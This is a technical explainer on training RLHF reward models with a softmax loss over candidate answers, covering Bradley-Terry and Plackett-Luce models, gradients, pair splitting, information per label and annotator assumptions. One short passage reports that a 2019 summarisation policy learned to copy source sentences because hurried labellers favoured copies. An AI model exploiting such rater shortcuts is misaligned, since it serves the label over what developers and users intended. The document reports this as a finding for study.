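# Training Reward Models with a Softmax over Candidate Answers: What the Best-of-n Likelihood Assumes and Where It Misleads

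## Reward models and the practice of choosing the best answer

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers train it to improve a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, so developers collect judgements from people and fit the reward model to them. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read, and developers can use these scores to train the policy or filter its answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

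The judgement is often a choice: an annotator sees several answers to one prompt and marks the best. Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and four answers to it:

- A: "Canberra."
- B: "It's Canberra."
- C: "Canberra, a city planned as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Parliament has met there since 1927."
- D: "Sydney."

These four answers are the candidate set, and the one the annotator marks is the chosen answer. A and B are near-duplicates that differ in wording, but an annotator values them equally and for the same reasons. C is also correct and adds background that some readers want and others skip. D is wrong. A careful annotator could mark A, B or C, and the record will then show one winner and three losers, although two of those losers are correct. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran their experiment on a question of this kind, whether Oppenheimer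 won a Nobel Prize, with a terse correct answer from GPT-3.5 and a fuller correct one from GPT-4.

### Why annotators compare instead of scoring

The annotator could instead give each answer a mark out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for absolute numbers in early experiments at OpenAI and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Ratings were also inconsistent in a study of simulated robots, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where eight participants often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar returns.

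Ratings also cluster at the ends of the scale. On a film site, for example, the best items may all have the maximum rating, so the ratings cannot separate them, as Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity*. AI judges have the same problem. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two of them, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, assess descriptions of a simulated lander, once by ranking and once by scoring. Both were more accurate when they ranked. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of all possible pairs of its scores were ties, compared with 2.7% for its rankings.

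Most published findings favour comparisons over ratings, according to Fageot and colleagues, who know of only one paper that argues the opposite. The claim that comparing is *easier* has weaker support. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) presents it as an assumption behind the method's popularity, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) accepts it but adds that a comparison carries relatively little information per label. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the reverse in a study with 20 participants, who gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences. On one task, where the two video clips looked very similar, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating. The clips showed simulated robots, and text may behave differently, but A and B above are also hard to choose between. Consistency is a better argument for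 comparisons than ease, though comparing takes annotators longer.

### From prompt to trained policy

Training a policy takes far more judgements than people can give. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million prompt-answer pairs, but had only 5,000 human choices for their simpler tasks and 60,000 for their main summarisation models. The reward model has to supply the rest, for answers that did not exist when the annotators made their choices.

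The pipeline begins with a prompt and a few candidates sampled from what is called the base distribution. This can be the initial policy, as in the initial data of Ziegler and colleagues (2019), or a mixture of several models. An annotator then chooses the best candidate. In the 2019 work, a person hired through the labelling company Scale AI read the prompt with its four continuations or summaries and returned the position of the best one. A language model can also be the annotator. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the spread of AI judges to the cost of human preference data.

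The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single score. For the Canberra question, it would score the prompt with A, then the prompt with B, and so on. It is trained on the annotator's choices with the softmax loss, which divides the chosen answer's exponentiated reward by the sum of the exponentiated rewards over the candidate set, then takes minus the log of the result. If the annotator marked A, an update tends to raise the score of A and lower those of B, C and D. The standard reward model scores each answer alone, even though the annotator saw all four side by side.

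The finished reward model can then train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step, and they did not optimise the raw score. They used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

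where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The policy currently gives the answer with probability π(y | x), and the starting model gave it with probability ρ(y | x). If the policy comes to write "Canberra." ten times as often as the starting model did, that answer loses β log 10, or about 2.3β, of its reward. The penalty holds the policy near the region where the reward model has seen data, and it helps keep the text coherent.

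Even so, the policy drifts, and its new answers may look unlike the ones the annotators judged. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept collecting choices on fresh answers and retraining the reward model as the policy trained. For style tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, choices among the starting model's answers worked about as well. Ziegler and colleagues found that continuous collection made bugs hard to fix and label quality hard to control. They recommended collecting a batch of choices, training on it, and then collecting the next batch on the improved policy's answers.

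A policy trained this way learns what annotators pick, which may differ from what the developers had in mind. The 2019 summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They preferred the results even to summaries written by people, though the researchers disagreed. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers in a hurry followed a simple rule of selecting a summary if it copied.

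### Two meanings of "best of n"

"Best of n" can describe a task in which an annotator sees n answers and picks the best one. That choice becomes a label in a reward model's training data. The question about Canberra is an example with n = 4.

"Best of n" can also describe a way of selecting outputs, usually called best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, a trained reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top one. The policy does not change. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used this method to test reward models. It sampled eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had each trained reward model pick one, and measured how much better the picks were than a random draw from the same eight. One of the reward models had been trained on randomly queried pairs. The number of answers compared in a training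 question does not have to match the number available at selection, so a reward model trained on choices between two answers can select among eight or eighty.

Developers can also combine the two in one project, since they may keep the winners of best-of-n sampling as new training data for the policy. A related use is filtering a large pool of answers to many prompts by score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that this depends on how scores compare between prompts, which the common benchmarks do not test. For example, choosing the best of four answers about Canberra does not directly show whether that answer should score higher than a good answer about tax law.

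### Where the choice model comes from

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces the statistical models behind the softmax loss back to Thurstone in 1927. These models assume that each option has an unobserved value and that people choose as if they perceived it with random error. For reward models, this value is the latent reward.

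Bradley and Terry gave the version for pairs in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that it wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and D has strength 1, annotators pick A over D three times in four. If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward, the probability becomes a logistic function of the difference in rewards, which is the form used in machine learning.

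Luce applied the same rule to larger sets in 1959. If C, also with strength 3, is added to the choice, the probabilities become 3/7 for A, 3/7 for C and 1/7 for D. The odds of A against D are still three to one, because under this rule the odds between two answers do not depend on which others are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In 1975, Plackett treated a full ranking as a series of such choices, each from the items that remain. The order C, A, D then has probability 3/7 × 3/4, or 9/28. With only two items, the resulting Plackett-Luce model is the Bradley-Terry model.

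Each strength belongs to a particular item, so it can't be used to score an answer that nobody has compared. McFadden's choice models of the 1970s made an option's value depend on measured attributes, so an economist could estimate, for example, the appeal of a new train service from its price and speed. A reward model does the same for answers, except that a neural network computes the value from the text instead of from a list of attributes.

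Ziegler and colleagues brought the n-way choice to the fine-tuning of language models. They asked annotators to choose among four answers so that each prompt had to be read only once. Their summarisation prompts ran to 500 tokens (word fragments) and the summaries to 75. At full length, comparing a pair requires reading 650 tokens and yields one result, while comparing four requires reading 800 and shows that the winner beat three others. With a six-word question, reading the prompt only once saves very little. OpenAI reported that, on the style tasks, 5,000 four-way choices were enough to train a model that annotators preferred to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

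### What developers use now

Most reward models still learn from pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) call pairs the canonical format in *RewardBench 2*, and Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. In a recent example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single pass over human preference pairs. Even when annotators see more than two answers, the data may end up as pairs. Lambert recounts that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers and then split each ranking into all its pairs, giving six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

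Larger sets are nonetheless in current use. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons, in which 3,603 annotators from five countries each chose one preferred answer out of four. They report that preference datasets typically show at most four answers. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained a reward model for images, video and text with the softmax loss over all the candidates to a prompt. About 35% of their 436,000 samples had more than two answers, and the rest were pairs. Unlike the usual design, their model processes all the candidates in one pass, and an answer's score can depend on the ones placed before it.

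Evaluation has moved further than training towards sets of more than two answers, though unevenly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes accuracy at ranking pairs of outputs as the primary measure. Malik and colleagues compare nine text benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks, and four of these use more than two candidates. Their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% expected with pairs. The exception is a group of 102 prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a single winner would make no sense. Sets of four can also serve as questions for an AI judge, as in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which shuffled the answers and asked the judge to choose the best. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on pairs and tested them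 on these larger sets.

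## The softmax loss and its versions for pairs and rankings

Suppose that a half-trained reward model scores the four answers about Australia's capital as follows: A gets 1.0, B gets 0.5, C gets 0 and D gets −1. The annotator has marked B. The softmax loss turns the four scores into four probabilities of winning, and it is large if B's probability was small. For a prompt x with candidates y₁ to yₙ, of which y_b is the chosen answer,

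p_i = exp(r(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j))

L = −log p_b = −r(x, y_b) + log Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j))

Training minimises the average of L over all recorded choices. This is the same as maximising the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the choices annotators made. The loss is therefore also called the best-of-n likelihood objective.

In the example, the exponentials of the scores are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 5.735. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.474 for A, 0.287 for B, 0.174 for C and 0.064 for D. The loss is −log 0.287, or 1.247. Random guessing, with the same score for all four answers, would give a loss of log 4, or 1.386, so this model does only slightly better.

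### The gradient and the exact-match target

The gradient tells us how the loss changes when one score changes. The second term of L, the log of the sum, has the derivative p_i with respect to the score of candidate i. The first term adds −1 for the chosen answer and nothing for the others. Together,

∂L/∂r_i = p_i − t_i

where t_i is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for every other candidate. These ones and zeros are the exact-match target, here (0, 1, 0, 0). The four gradients are 0.474 for A, −0.713 for B, 0.174 for C and 0.064 for D.

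Training moves each score against its gradient, so B's score goes up and the rest go down. If the four scores could move independently, subtracting the gradients once would change them to 0.526, 1.213, −0.174 and −1.064, and B's probability would rise from 0.29 to 0.54. But in a neural network the same weights compute all four scores, so a change that raises the score of "It's Canberra." will usually raise the score of "Canberra." too.

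A and D both have a target of 0, although A is correct. The update pushes A's score down seven times as strongly as D's, only because the model currently scores A higher. That is sensible if A really is worse than B, since a high-scoring loser is then the model's biggest mistake. If A is as good as B, the push is an error, and only other records in which an answer like A wins can correct it.

With many annotators, such corrections do happen. Suppose a share q_i of them picks candidate i from the same set. The average gradient is then p_i − q_i, so training settles where the model's probabilities match the shares. If 40% pick A, 40% pick B and 20% pick C, A and B end up with equal scores, each log 2 (about 0.69) above C. Nobody picked D, so the loss keeps falling as D's score decreases without limit.

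Most candidate sets get only one label, however, so the model has to average across similar prompts, through its shared weights. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five different labellers to measure agreement. On four-way choices about sentiment and about summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers themselves agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With that much disagreement, even a perfect reward model would have a loss well above zero on new choices.

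### Scores from different prompts

Adding 100 to all four scores in the example multiplies each exponential by exp(100). This factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradients don't change. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each softmax covers answers to only one prompt. A reward model that gives its best answer about Canberra a 1 and its best answer about tax law a 5 therefore fits the choices exactly as well as one that gives them a 5 and a 1, as long as the gaps between scores within each prompt are the same.

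Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions give the same choice probabilities and, when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the same best policy. That policy weights each answer by its starting probability times exp(r/β), then rescales the weights to sum to one for each prompt, which again cancels the prompt-dependent term.

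So the missing zero point does not affect best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to one prompt, or change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning. It can make reinforcement learning noisier, and Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects normalised their rewards to reduce the variance. It also matters to a developer who ranks answers to many prompts together or discards every answer below a fixed score.

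Multiplying the scores, unlike adding a constant to them, changes the probabilities. Doubling the scores to 2, 1, 0 and −2 lowers B's probability to 0.242 and raises the loss to 1.42. Choices therefore contain information about the size of the gaps between scores, but none about their level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that losses over whole lists learn an absolute reward scale, while pairs teach only differences. This seems wrong, because pairs also determine the size of the gaps, and the level stays free in both cases. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) correctly states that adding a constant to the scores does not change the probability of a ranking of any length.

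Any comparison between prompts therefore needs a further convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 over the training prompts and the starting model's answers. This keeps the scale the same from one reward model to the next, which matters because the penalty strength β has to be chosen relative to that scale. But the same shift applies to every prompt, so if the Canberra scores were 3 points too high compared with the tax scores, they are still too high by the rescaled equivalent of 3 points.

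A developer could instead subtract from each score the average score of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. A score of 0 would then mean that an answer is as good as the starting model's usual answer to that prompt. But this would treat the usual answers to easy and hard questions as equally good, which may be far from true. Data that relate the quality of answers across prompts would be better. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out that their analysis extends easily to comparisons between answers to different prompts, though an annotator might find it strange to judge which of two answers better serves its own question.

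### The 2019 training recipe

Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model as a copy of the language model they would train as the policy, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They added a linear layer with random initial weights to produce the score. They then trained the model on the recorded choices with the softmax loss, using a learning rate of 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 8 choices for the style tasks and 32 for summarisation.

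They made one pass (an epoch) over the data because they had few human labels and a second pass risked overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They finished with the normalisation to mean 0 and variance 1. When they kept collecting choices while the policy trained, they retrained the reward model 19 more times, each time starting from the original language model with a new random layer and making one pass over all the labels collected so far.

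Their paper prints the loss without its minus sign, as the expected log-probability of the chosen answer. Minimising that expression would push the probability of the chosen answer towards zero. Since people preferred the resulting policies, the training code presumably had the correct sign, but anyone who copies the printed formula needs to add the minus sign.

The recipe has changed little. According to Lambert, the linear layer usually takes the representation at the answer's last token as input, and training for a single epoch is still the most common practice. In code, a standard cross-entropy function takes the four scores and the position of the chosen answer. Such functions usually prevent overflow by subtracting the highest score from every score before exponentiating, which does not change the loss because all the scores shift by the same amount.

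### Two candidates and full rankings

With two candidates, a winner w and a loser l, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(r_w) gives

p_w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l))) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), which is the Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient is −σ(r_l − r_w) for the winner and the same number with a plus sign for the loser. If the model scores the two answers equally, each gets a push of 0.5. If it already puts the winner 3 points ahead, the push falls to about 0.05, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong or finds close.

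For a full ranking, the Plackett-Luce model applies the softmax again and again. Suppose that the annotator ranks the answers B, A, C, D. The probability of this order is the probability that B wins among all four, times the probability that A wins among A, C and D, times the probability that C beats D:

0.287 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.140

In general, if y₍₁₎ is the best answer and y₍ₙ₎ the worst,

P(ranking) = Π_k exp(r(x, y₍ₖ₎)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(r(x, y₍ⱼ₎))

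with k running from 1 to n. The last factor is always 1, because only one answer remains. The loss is minus the log of the product, so it is a sum of softmax losses, one for each stage, and comes to 1.967 in the example. The best-of-n loss is the first term of that sum. Lambert mentions the early open models Starling 7B and 34B as examples of RLHF with a loss of this kind.

Many developers have data or software for pairs only. They can split the annotator's choice of B into three pairs, B over A, B over C and B over D, and add up the three Bradley-Terry losses. The table gives the gradient on each answer under the three treatments.

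| Answer | Score | B marked best | B's win split into three pairs | Ranking B, A, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.474 | 0.622 | 0.139 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.713 | −1.182 | −0.713 |
| C | 0 | 0.174 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| D | −1 | 0.064 | 0.182 | 0.423 |

When the loss uses the ranking, which records that A came second, the downward push on A falls from 0.474 to 0.139, and most of the downward push goes to D, which lost at every stage. The split into pairs gives results closer to the plain best-of-four loss but spreads the pushes more evenly. A's push is 3.4 times D's, compared with 7.4 times under the best-of-four loss.

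### When splitting into pairs is safe

The pairs and the softmax produce different updates, but they lead to the same rewards if annotators choose by the softmax rule. If the four scores above are the latent rewards and annotators make 1,000 choices from this set, A wins about 474 times and B about 287 times. Each win for A produces the pair "A beats B", each win for B produces "B beats A", and wins for C and D produce no pair between A and B. So A wins 474 of the 761 pairs, or about 62%, which matches the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 0.5.

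This result holds for any rewards. Among the split pairs that compare candidates i and j, candidate i wins a share p_i / (p_i + p_j). Both probabilities have the sum over all four exponentials as their denominator, so it cancels and leaves exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)). The gradients therefore balance at the true rewards. Candidate j wins with probability p_j, and each win pushes r_i down by p_i / (p_i + p_j). Candidate i wins with probability p_i, and each win pushes r_i up by p_j / (p_i + p_j). Multiplying the probability by the size of the push gives p_i p_j / (p_i + p_j) in both cases. The pair loss is convex in the rewards, so this minimum is unique up to adding a constant to every reward, and with enough data the split pairs recover the right gaps.

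*Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) relies on this to estimate pairwise win probabilities from the winners of larger sets. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) makes the corresponding argument for all the pairs in a full ranking. The cancellation is another form of IIA, so the guarantee doesn't hold when IIA fails.

Some kinds of records break the guarantee even when the softmax model is true. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that taking every pair from a partial ordering can leave an error that no amount of data removes. For example, suppose annotators mark only the *worst* of three answers, where one good answer has strength 3 (the exponential of its reward) and two poor ones have strength 1 each. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each poor answer comes last 45% of the time and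 the good one 10% of the time. Splitting these records into "beats the worst" pairs gives the good answer 4.5 to 1 odds of beating each poor one, while the true odds are 3 to 1. Splitting is harmless when annotators mark a single best answer, but developers can't assume the same for "worst" marks or unordered sets of acceptable answers.

The split pairs also depend on one another. All three pairs from B's win have the same winner and the same prompt, and if the annotator clicked on B by mistake, all three are wrong. Someone who counts them as three separate judgements will be too confident in the result. One remedy is to use each answer in only one pair. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does this for its statistical tests, because pairs without a common answer are independent under the Plackett-Luce model. But a ranking of four answers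 then yields only two pairs instead of six, and a single best answer yields only one instead of three.

OpenAI ran into the problem with the rankings for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. This happened because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the pairs amounts to eight passes over each answer. OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a batch. The model then scores each answer only once per pass, which also saves computation because nine answers need nine scores, while 36 separate pairs need 72.

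Averaging the loss within each prompt also keeps prompts with more answers from counting for more just because they yield more pairs, as Lambert explains. Without the average, a ranking of nine answers would have six times the weight of a ranking of four. With it, both have the same weight, which may be too little for the longer ranking, since it contains more information. The Plackett-Luce loss doesn't require this choice, because each ranking contributes its own log-probability, with one term for each stage.

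### What the full likelihood gains

Zhu and colleagues compared the two treatments of rankings mathematically, assuming that an annotator ranks K answers to each of n prompts according to the Plackett-Luce model. One estimator maximises the likelihood of the whole rankings. The other splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

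The theorems need several conditions. The true reward must be a linear function of d known features of the prompt and answer, as if the developer froze the language model and trained only the final linear layer. The features must have length at most L. The weights must have length at most B and add up to zero, which settles the free constant. For the pair estimator, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out a small regularisation term, the error is then at most

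C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

where C is an unspecified constant and γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)). The bound for the full likelihood has the same form, with an extra factor of K⁴ inside the square root and a smaller γ of exp(−4LB). In both cases, four times as many rankings halve the bound.

Taken literally, the bounds favour the pairwise estimator. With K = 4, LB = 1 and the same C in both, the bound for the full likelihood is about 90 times larger. Zhu and colleagues think the K⁴ comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness, and a second theorem supports them. It shows that, for large n, the errors of both estimators follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the full likelihood has the smaller variance. This agrees with the general result that maximising the true likelihood uses a large sample as efficiently as possible.

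They also ran a simulation with three features, rankings of four and of nine answers, and between 10 and 500 samples. Both estimators converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four. The simulated annotator followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about human annotators. The theory also doesn't cover training the whole network, which is the usual case.

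For single best answers, the same general result favours the softmax loss over splitting each choice into pairs, but the advantage may be small. When all four candidates have equal scores, the softmax gradient is −3/4 for the winner and 1/4 for each loser, and the gradient from the three pairs is twice that. At that point the losses differ only in step size, but they diverge as the rewards move apart. The choice between them probably matters less than avoiding the repeated pairs that caused OpenAI's overfitting.

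More seriously, the theorems for both estimators measure error along the differences between answers that the data contain, so they guarantee little about kinds of answer that annotators rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that always gives the top-scoring one falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A rarely seen answer can get a high score by luck, and the policy will then pick it. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score before choosing solves the problem in their example. They regard the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting model as a practical substitute for this margin.

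### Annotation cost and information

People usually argue for larger sets of answers by counting the pairwise comparisons they imply. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) shows that an ordered list of the best m out of k answers implies m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs. With four answers, picking the best one gives three pairs, ranking the top two gives five, and ranking all four gives six. This count overstates the value of larger sets because the pairs are correlated.

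Fisher information is a better measure. It describes how precisely a record determines the rewards, and its inverse is the variance of the best estimate from a large sample. If the candidates are independent draws from the base distribution and their rewards are nearly equal, a softmax choice among m answers contributes information in proportion to (m − 1)/m, the expected spread among m random draws as a fraction of the spread in the whole population. For a pair this is 1/2, so a best-of-n choice gives as much information as 2(n − 1)/n separate pairs. For a ranking, we add the information from each stage, from m = n down to m = 2.

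| Record | Answers to read | Pairs implied | Worth in separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Best two of four, in order | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Best of nine | 9 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 36 | 12.3 |

Choosing a single best answer never gives more information than two pairwise comparisons, however large the set. Because annotators must read more answers, the best of four gives more information per word read than a pair only if the prompt is more than twice as long as an answer. The long summarisation prompts of Ziegler and colleagues easily meet this condition, but the Canberra question doesn't, so pairs would give more information per word there. These figures assume that candidates are close in quality and that annotators follow the softmax rule at every stage, so they are only a rough guide for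 planning.

Rankings look much better because the annotator has already read every answer, but ordering the rest takes extra work. Finding the best of four answers takes three comparisons, while sorting all four can take five, and the extra comparisons may be between equally bad answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* argues that ranking five answers is faster than judging all ten of their pairs separately. That is plausible, but ten separate judgements contain more information. By the calculation above, a ranking of five gives as much information as 5.4 separate pairs, so it is more efficient only if it takes less than about 54% of the time needed to judge all ten.

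People can also hold only a few items in mind, so Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small sets and cite a recommendation of no more than seven options. Some of the InstructGPT rankings were longer than that.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has a vision-language model rank three, four or five observations at a time, and compares the Plackett-Luce loss on these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs within them. It also tests whether one ranking per round can replace several pairwise queries. This could greatly reduce the number of model queries an AI judge needs, because one of the pairwise methods compared uses two queries for every pair.

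### The same loss on a policy

The softmax loss can also train a policy directly, without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy π that maximises the reward minus the penalty for leaving the starting model ρ. For that policy, the reward of an answer equals β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term contains a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute, but it is the same for all candidates and so cancels in the softmax. A developer can therefore replace r(x, y) in the loss with β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) and train the policy itself to fit the choices. DPO usually works with pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues also derive the version for rankings. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the version with one winner and several losers. For each instruction,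 the researchers generated one answer that met all the requirements and three that did not, by dropping half of the subjective requirements, dropping all of them, or reversing them. On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, training with three losers instead of one raised strict accuracy from 76.3% to 79.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 76.5% to 80.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. Each figure comes from a single run, and the policy with three losers also trained on more answers, so the gain may come as much from the additional text as from the form of the loss.

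## What the loss assumes about the annotator

Maximising the likelihood recovers the latent rewards only if annotators choose by the softmax rule. That rule follows from an account of choice that economists call a random utility model. The annotator forms an impression of each candidate, equal to its latent reward plus a random error, and marks the candidate with the highest total. For candidate i,

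u_i = r_i + ε_i

The errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. The probability that an error is below t is exp(−exp(−t)). If A, B, C and D have latent rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −1, the annotator usually marks A or B, but about one time in 16 the errors are large enough to make the annotator mark D, "Sydney.", instead of the other three.

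### From Gumbel errors to the softmax

Suppose that the total for candidate b comes out at u. It wins if every other total is below u. For candidate j, this happens with probability

P(u_j < u) = exp(−exp(r_j − u))

Because the errors are independent, the probability that all the others fall below u is the product of these terms. The total for b itself has the density exp(r_b − u) × exp(−exp(r_b − u)). Multiplying this density by the product and integrating over all values of u gives

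P(b wins) = ∫ exp(r_b − u) × exp(−S exp(−u)) du, where S = Σ_j exp(r_j)

The substitution s = exp(−u) turns the integral into exp(r_b) ∫ exp(−S s) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity. This equals exp(r_b) / S, which is the softmax probability.

Thurstone's older model assumes Gaussian errors, which give no such simple formula for four candidates. For pairs, the shape of the error distribution hardly matters, because with a Gaussian of the right width the two models' probabilities differ by less than one percentage point at every reward gap. The derivation's other assumptions matter more.

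### Where real annotators depart from the model

The derivation gives each answer one reward, whoever the annotator is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that this still allows some disagreement. There, each annotator adds a personal bias to the shared value of each answer, and the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the question. The softmax follows again if the biases are independent Gumbel draws with the same spread. Independence means that a person's bias on one answer can't predict their bias on another. In reality, whether someone likes the background in C surely predicts what they think of other detailed answers.

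The softmax also assumes that an annotator's errors on the candidates in a set are independent. They are correlated if an annotator who distrusts one-word replies marks down both "Canberra." and "Sydney." for that reason, and the correlation is strongest between near-duplicates. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe models with correlated Gaussian errors that allow for this.

The loss assumes that the annotator's errors are the same size on every prompt. If the errors are s times as large, the same derivation gives a softmax over r/s, so the choices determine only that ratio. Suppose r is 1 higher for the better of two answers, both on an arithmetic question and on a request for a poem, but the errors are half the standard size for arithmetic and twice the standard size for poems. Annotators then pick the better answer 88% of the time for arithmetic and 62% for the poem, and the reward model learns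 gaps of 2 and 0.5. A policy trained on these rewards will change more on arithmetic, although the gain in quality is the same.

The softmax also assumes that the annotator reads every candidate. If an annotator instead reads two of the four at random and reliably marks the better one, and the candidates from best to worst are A, B, C and D, then A wins half the time, B a third and C a sixth. The model learns the right order, but a gap of only 0.41 between A and B, even though this annotator would never pick B after reading both. The error is worse if the chance of skipping an answer depends on the answer itself. If annotators skip long answers, the reward model will learn that long answers are bad.

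Finally, the annotator must choose, even if all the answers are bad or several are equally good. When all four are bad, the least bad one gets the same kind of label as an excellent answer. Ties do no harm if annotators break them at random, because equal shares lead to equal rewards. But people may break ties by habit. If they choose the longer answer in 70% of ties, the model learns to give it a reward 0.85 higher for length alone.

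Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, ran into this problem while building a dialogue benchmark at Upwork. In a pilot study, annotators struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently. The researchers concluded that people mostly see reasonableness as a yes-or-no matter and that forcing a comparison adds noise and lowers agreement, so they asked annotators for a yes or no instead.

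### What a single pick shows

If the annotator marks B, we learn only that B had the highest total in this set, not whether B is good, whether A came close, or whether D is wrong.

Losing one comparison is therefore weak evidence that an answer is bad. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and D has a reward 3 points lower. Each good answer loses 67% of the time, and about two-thirds of the losers are good answers. Now suppose we don't know whether A is good or as bad as D. A would lose 67% of the time if it were good and 98% if it were bad, so seeing it lose once multiplies the odds that it is bad by only 1.45.

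### Two equally good answers, with many labels and with one

Suppose the set contains only A and B, and their latent rewards are equal. With many annotators, each answer wins about half the time. If the model puts B ahead by d, its average loss is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = 0, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. No reward model can do better, so a loss of 0.693 on such pairs is a sign of success. For three equally good answers the floor is ln 3, or about 1.099.

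With a single label for B, the loss is −log σ(d). It falls from 0.693 at d = 0 to 0.127 at d = 2 and 0.007 at d = 5, and it never reaches a minimum. If the model is flexible enough to move these two scores without affecting others, every training step widens the gap, though more and more slowly. The predicted probability that B is better therefore approaches 1, even though the only evidence is one choice by a person who had to pick something.

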